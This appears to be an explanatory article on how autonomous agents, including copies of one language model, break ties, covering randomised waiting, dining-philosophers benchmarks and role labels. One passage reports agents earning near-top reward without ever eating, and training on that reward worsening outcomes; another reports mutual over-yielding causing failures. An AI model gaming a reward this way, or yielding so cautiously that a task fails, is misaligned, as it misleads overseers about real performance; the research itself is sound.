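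A car can stop within seconds, but the drivers behind it have to stop too. A driver doing 80 km/h who takes a second to react and then brakes hard needs nearly 60 metres. On an elevated road with a bend or heavy traffic, drivers may not be able to see that far ahead. A stopped car is also in the way on a route that an ambulance needs, even if it stopped gently, so stopping is worth less there than was assumed in the earlier threshold.

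### What to do with the extra time

Defenders of stopping can reply that it only has to give the agents time to use another tie-breaking method. Stopping is meant to do this under the COLREGs, and Grover and colleagues' robots use it this way.

Agents can often avoid conflict by slowing down instead of stopping. At the blind corner described earlier, two agents had one second, enough for two coin tosses, which left them in conflict one time in four. If both slow to a fifth of their speed, they have five seconds, enough for ten tosses, and the risk falls to about one in a thousand, even if they haven't agreed on a side beforehand.

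Agents that have already stopped need a rule for starting again. "Wait until the other one goes" works unless the other agent follows the same rule, in which case neither moves. Computer networks have long used random waiting times instead. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow gap, and each waits a random time of up to 10 seconds and then goes, unless the other has already started. If each car takes half a second to notice that the other is moving, both will start in about 10% of attempts. They then stop and draw new times. The chance of three clashes in a row is about one in a thousand. The first car sets off after 3.3 seconds on average.

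Random waiting times would work between cars from different makers if the draws are independent and both cars can stop again in time. But if one maker's cars draw shorter waiting times, they will usually go first. If both makers cut the maximum from 10 seconds to 2, the cars clash in 44% of attempts. A regulator could prevent that by setting one range of waiting times for every car, without deciding which maker's car goes first.

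## Do copies of one model coordinate or collide?

Developers often build teams from several copies of one language model, so two agents that meet may be copies of each other. Copies share habits, which makes it easier for them to settle on the same option even where nobody has written a rule, but also makes them likely to collide when they need to act differently.

Suppose two copies get the same instructions, can't see each other's choice, and each pick the first of two options 90% of the time. By the clash formula, they match 82% of the time and differ only 18% of the time, so a strong habit helps when they need to match but hurts when they need to differ. The best way for them to differ is to choose evenly at random, which works half the time with two options and 1 − 1/n of the time with n.

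*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives a simple example of a problem in which agents must make different choices. Two identical robots must take different charging bays, but both drive to the same one.

### The same answer, wanted or not

Ballestero and colleagues measured both effects by asking 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter. Some could give any valid answer, some had to match a partner, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction. The table shows how often two answers agreed:

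| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of one model matched more than twice as often as people when trying to match, but also about seven times as often when trying to differ. The worst model, Gemma 3 27B, gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time when told to differ, while DeepSeek-R1 did so only 11% of the time.

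The models understood the task. When they had to differ, their written reasoning was mostly about finding an obscure answer, but two copies looking for an obscure answer often find the same one. Copies differed more often when Ballestero and colleagues told each model to list 100 valid answers and pick one at random, agreeing only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, seemed to help copies differ but made them worse at matching.

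Copies of a model can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, because they may be playing different roles. In the pet game, Hayler and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy. This made the models rely more on the light, as if a copy would be certain to think of the same code, but they had no consistent code. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information. When told that its partner was a copy, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to identify the animal.

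### Five philosophers and five forks

Computer scientists studied differing problems long before language models existed. The best-known is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, and puts them down afterwards. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to release another, so nobody ever eats. The rule "everyone use your own left" causes deadlock at this table, although it works well in the passing game.

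One way to prevent deadlock is to number the forks from 1 to 5 and have every philosopher pick up the lower-numbered of its two forks first. In a deadlock, each philosopher would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one. The numbers would then have to rise all the way around the table and back to the first fork, which is impossible.

If the forks are numbered in order around the table, this rule makes four philosophers start on the same side and the fifth, who sits between forks 5 and 1, start on the other. A designer can therefore skip the numbering and have one philosopher start on the opposite side from the rest, but the philosophers must then know which of them is the exception.

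With randomisation, the philosophers don't need names or numbers. Each tosses a coin to decide which fork to reach for first, and puts it back if a neighbour has the other fork. The chance that all five reach for the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16, and they can toss again after a failure. As with other coin-tossing methods, they can't be certain of succeeding by any given deadline.

### Language models at the table

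In February 2026, Hasan and BusiReddyGari published DPBench, which seats copies of one language model at this table. At each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. An agent that gets both forks eats and releases them automatically. A run lasts at most 30 steps. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tested a program that chooses its moves at random.

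| Agents | Runs per setting | Deadlock when all act at once | 95% interval | Deadlock when they take turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 30 | 13% | 5–30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 59–88% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% | 0% |

When all five acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than random play. With so few runs, chance could explain GPT-5.2's result but not Gemini's.

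The program counted two kinds of failure as deadlock. It recorded the first as soon as every philosopher held exactly one fork, although any of them could still have put it down. It recorded the second when a run reached the time limit before all the philosophers had eaten their target number of meals. Claude Opus 4.5's failures when taking turns were of the second kind. It chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini, so its agents ran out of time without ever all holding one fork each.

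The environment also breaks some ties by giving a fork to the lower-numbered philosopher when two reach for it at once. Two robots reaching for the same tool would have no such rule, so the test may make the problem easier than it would be in practice.

### What stopped the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested the worst-performing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in different settings. All the agents still acted at the same time, and each setting had 20 or 30 runs.

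| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Goal removed from the instructions | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to vary the timing | 0% | 0.28 |
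| Odd–even grab order | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

After one round of messages, each agent knows the others' plans, but all five then revise their own at the same time. Three rounds let them respond to those revisions. Talking can't help agents that are identical in every respect, but these agents had different names, and their replies varied at random. With three rounds, they followed their announced plans 76% of the time.

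With 20 runs, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The runs with the odd–even order may provide even less evidence, because they all had identical throughput. Under this rule, even-numbered philosophers were to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, so they could never all hold forks on the same side. The rule worked because each agent knew its own number.

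However, the rule puts four of the five philosophers into pairs who both reach first for the fork between them, and the environment always gives that fork to the lower-numbered philosopher. If everyone follows the rule exactly and always wants to eat again, two of the five never eat. This setting did have the lowest fairness score in the study. The timeout rule should have counted runs in which two philosophers starved as deadlocks, so either the agents did not always follow the fork rule or the program applied the time limit differently from its description. The 0% deadlock rate may mean only that the philosophers were never all stuck at once.

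Hasan and BusiReddyGari also describe their "symmetry-breaking" instructions in two ways. The text they gave the agents advises them to sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing a fork, which is randomisation. But they attribute the low number of meals to an asymmetric rule that puts philosopher 0 at a disadvantage. The published instructions contain no such rule, so they are best read as a test of random timing.

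The improvement with ten philosophers is hard to explain. Suppose deadlocks happen when all the agents independently reach left at the start, and five agents do so 90% of the time. Ten agents would then do so 81% of the time (0.9²), but Gemini deadlocked in only 10% of runs. Llama's rate also fell, from 77% to 17%. Larger groups evidently behave differently in a way this calculation leaves out.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that whether agents deadlock depends on the protocol and not on the model's capability. Their evidence for the protocol's effect is strong for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model they tested with most of these changes. But GPT-5.2 deadlocked far less often than Gemini under the same protocol, so their claim that capability doesn't matter goes too far.

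### A high score without a meal

The follow-up covers newer models. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, let the agents act one at a time, in an order that the program shuffled every round. Each agent had five turns. Eating takes at least three, so nobody could eat twice, and a group could eat at most five meals. These are the results for five philosophers, from 30 runs per model:

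| Model | Deadlock | Average meals per run | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Taking turns doesn't by itself prevent deadlock. If every philosopher starts by taking its left fork, each will find that fork free, whatever the order of turns, and all five will hold one fork after the first round. Turns help only if an agent notices what its neighbours have done and does something different. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently did this more often than GPT-5.4, but the study has no random player for comparison, so it's unclear how good a 10% deadlock rate is.

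Mistral-Small's agents never ate, but they earned almost as much reward as Claude's. The reward for a run was 1 point for avoiding deadlock, plus half the throughput, minus 0.3 times the variance of the agents' meal counts, minus 0.1 times the share of actions spent waiting. Mistral avoided deadlock in 83% of runs and rarely chose to wait, so its reward was 0.833 − 0.006 = 0.827. For Claude, meals added about 0.05 to the reward, but their unequal distribution subtracted about 0.06, so Claude would have scored slightly higher if nobody had eaten.

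Such a reward encourages safety but not liveness. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained Qwen3-14B on it for 16 steps. The trained agents deadlocked in 90% of runs and ate even less than before training, though one short training run isn't enough to show that the reward caused this.

### One bit of difference

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave copies of one model both kinds of problem. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls. In some runs a target needed exactly one agent, and the pair took nothing if both went for it. In others it needed both agents at once. The agents couldn't communicate, but the instructions called one "Leader" and the other "Follower", except where the table says otherwise. It shows how often they took all eight targets:

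| Instructions | One agent per target | Both agents per target |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 97% |
| The same, with one agent's list of targets reversed | 95% | 0% |
| Predict the partner's move first | 73% | 87% |
| Theory of Scene, without roles | 13% | 100% |
| Theory of Scene, with roles | 99% | 100% |

Reversing one agent's list almost exactly swapped success and failure. Both agents tended to take the first target on their list, so they usually chose the same target when the lists were identical and different targets when one was reversed. Copies therefore match only if they also receive the problem in the same form. Hayler and colleagues found something similar when models wrote programs to play the pet game. The programs often relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) before "Katze" (cat) in German.

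Predicting the partner helped the agents differ, but not reliably. Their predictions were right more than 90% of the time when they had to match and only about 30% of the time when they had to differ. If an agent expects its copy to go left and therefore goes right, the copy may reason the same way and also go right. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports similar trouble in groups of ten. The agents often recognised that they were oscillating together but struggled to resolve it.

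Yuan and colleagues prove that two copies without roles, if they draw from the same probabilities, choose different targets with probability at most 7/8 when eight targets remain, and at most 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 when six, four and two remain. Together, these limits mean the copies can finish in the minimum four steps at most 27% of the time, whatever the model, instructions or temperature.

A single bit of information, the role, removes the limit, but it isn't enough to ensure coordination. The agents in the first row had roles and still collided. Theory of Scene adds a shared rule, under which each agent works out whether a target needs one agent or both, puts the targets in order, and takes the share its role indicates. This is close to Boutilier's convention, written in plain English. Even when one agent's list was reversed, the success rates were 99% and 93%, partly because the agents often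 sorted the names alphabetically.

### Newer models and other games

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that they were playing a single round against a copy of themselves. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best possible, with 0 for doing as well as a standard equilibrium without coordination. Several open models from Google's Gemma family did well at matching but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium in nearly every type of game, and they led the open models by a wide margin when players had to choose different actions.

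Copies with identical instructions can't reliably make different choices, so the two stronger models probably used some difference between the players. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe querying them as Player 1 and Player 2. If the models saw those names, the result shows that newer models can use a label that weaker ones ignore.

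Models can also use randomness if they recognise that they need it. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), agents on a triangular grid each take one of three roles and try to avoid the roles of their six neighbours. They can get stuck when no agent has a better role to switch to, although conflicts remain. When agents could roll a die, Claude Opus 5.5 moved away from its best local choice in 21 of 96 cases, and its group reached an arrangement without conflicts. Three other models almost never did this, and no model did without the die.

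Caution can make problems worse when agents need to act differently from each other. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Yielding works with human drivers, who take the initiative. The team built a simple tunnel scenario based on this case, and copies of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always got through it.

Copies did worse at a fragile bridge that collapses if both agents stay on it too long, so one must cross while the other waits. Grok's copies failed in 14% of runs, sometimes by collapsing the bridge. The team then added the instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, including any assignment of roles that the players could swap. The collapses stopped, but failures rose to 30% because each agent waited for the other to go first. The instruction had ruled out every solution, since the choice of who goes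 first is arbitrary.

### Teams from several developers

If copies collide because they are alike, mixing models should help, and in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment it cut unwanted agreement from 27% to 9%. But models from different developers also matched less often when matching was the goal, as on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions.

Mixing models helped much less in Yuan and colleagues' test. With ordinary instructions, two copies of Qwen divided all the targets in 41% of runs, two copies of Gemma-4-26B in 49%, and a mixed pair in 53%. The models probably differ less here because both see the same short list and tend to start at the top, whereas "name a city" leaves more room for different habits. When both agents had to take the same target, the mixed pair matched in 99% of runs, but Qwen and a smaller model from its own family matched in only 78%.

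Mixing models is an unreliable way to give agents different roles. Two different models are less likely to choose the same bay, but the difference doesn't assign either of them a bay. Mixing can also do harm when agents need to match, as with the language models trained on American and Indian road rules.

Agents that can exchange one message can create a difference between themselves. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent draws a random string of bits, all agents reveal their strings at once, and a fixed order on the strings assigns the roles. Two agents that each draw 20 bits will tie about once in a million attempts. The method works equally well for copies and for models from different developers, if they draw independently and agree whether the higher or lower string goes first.
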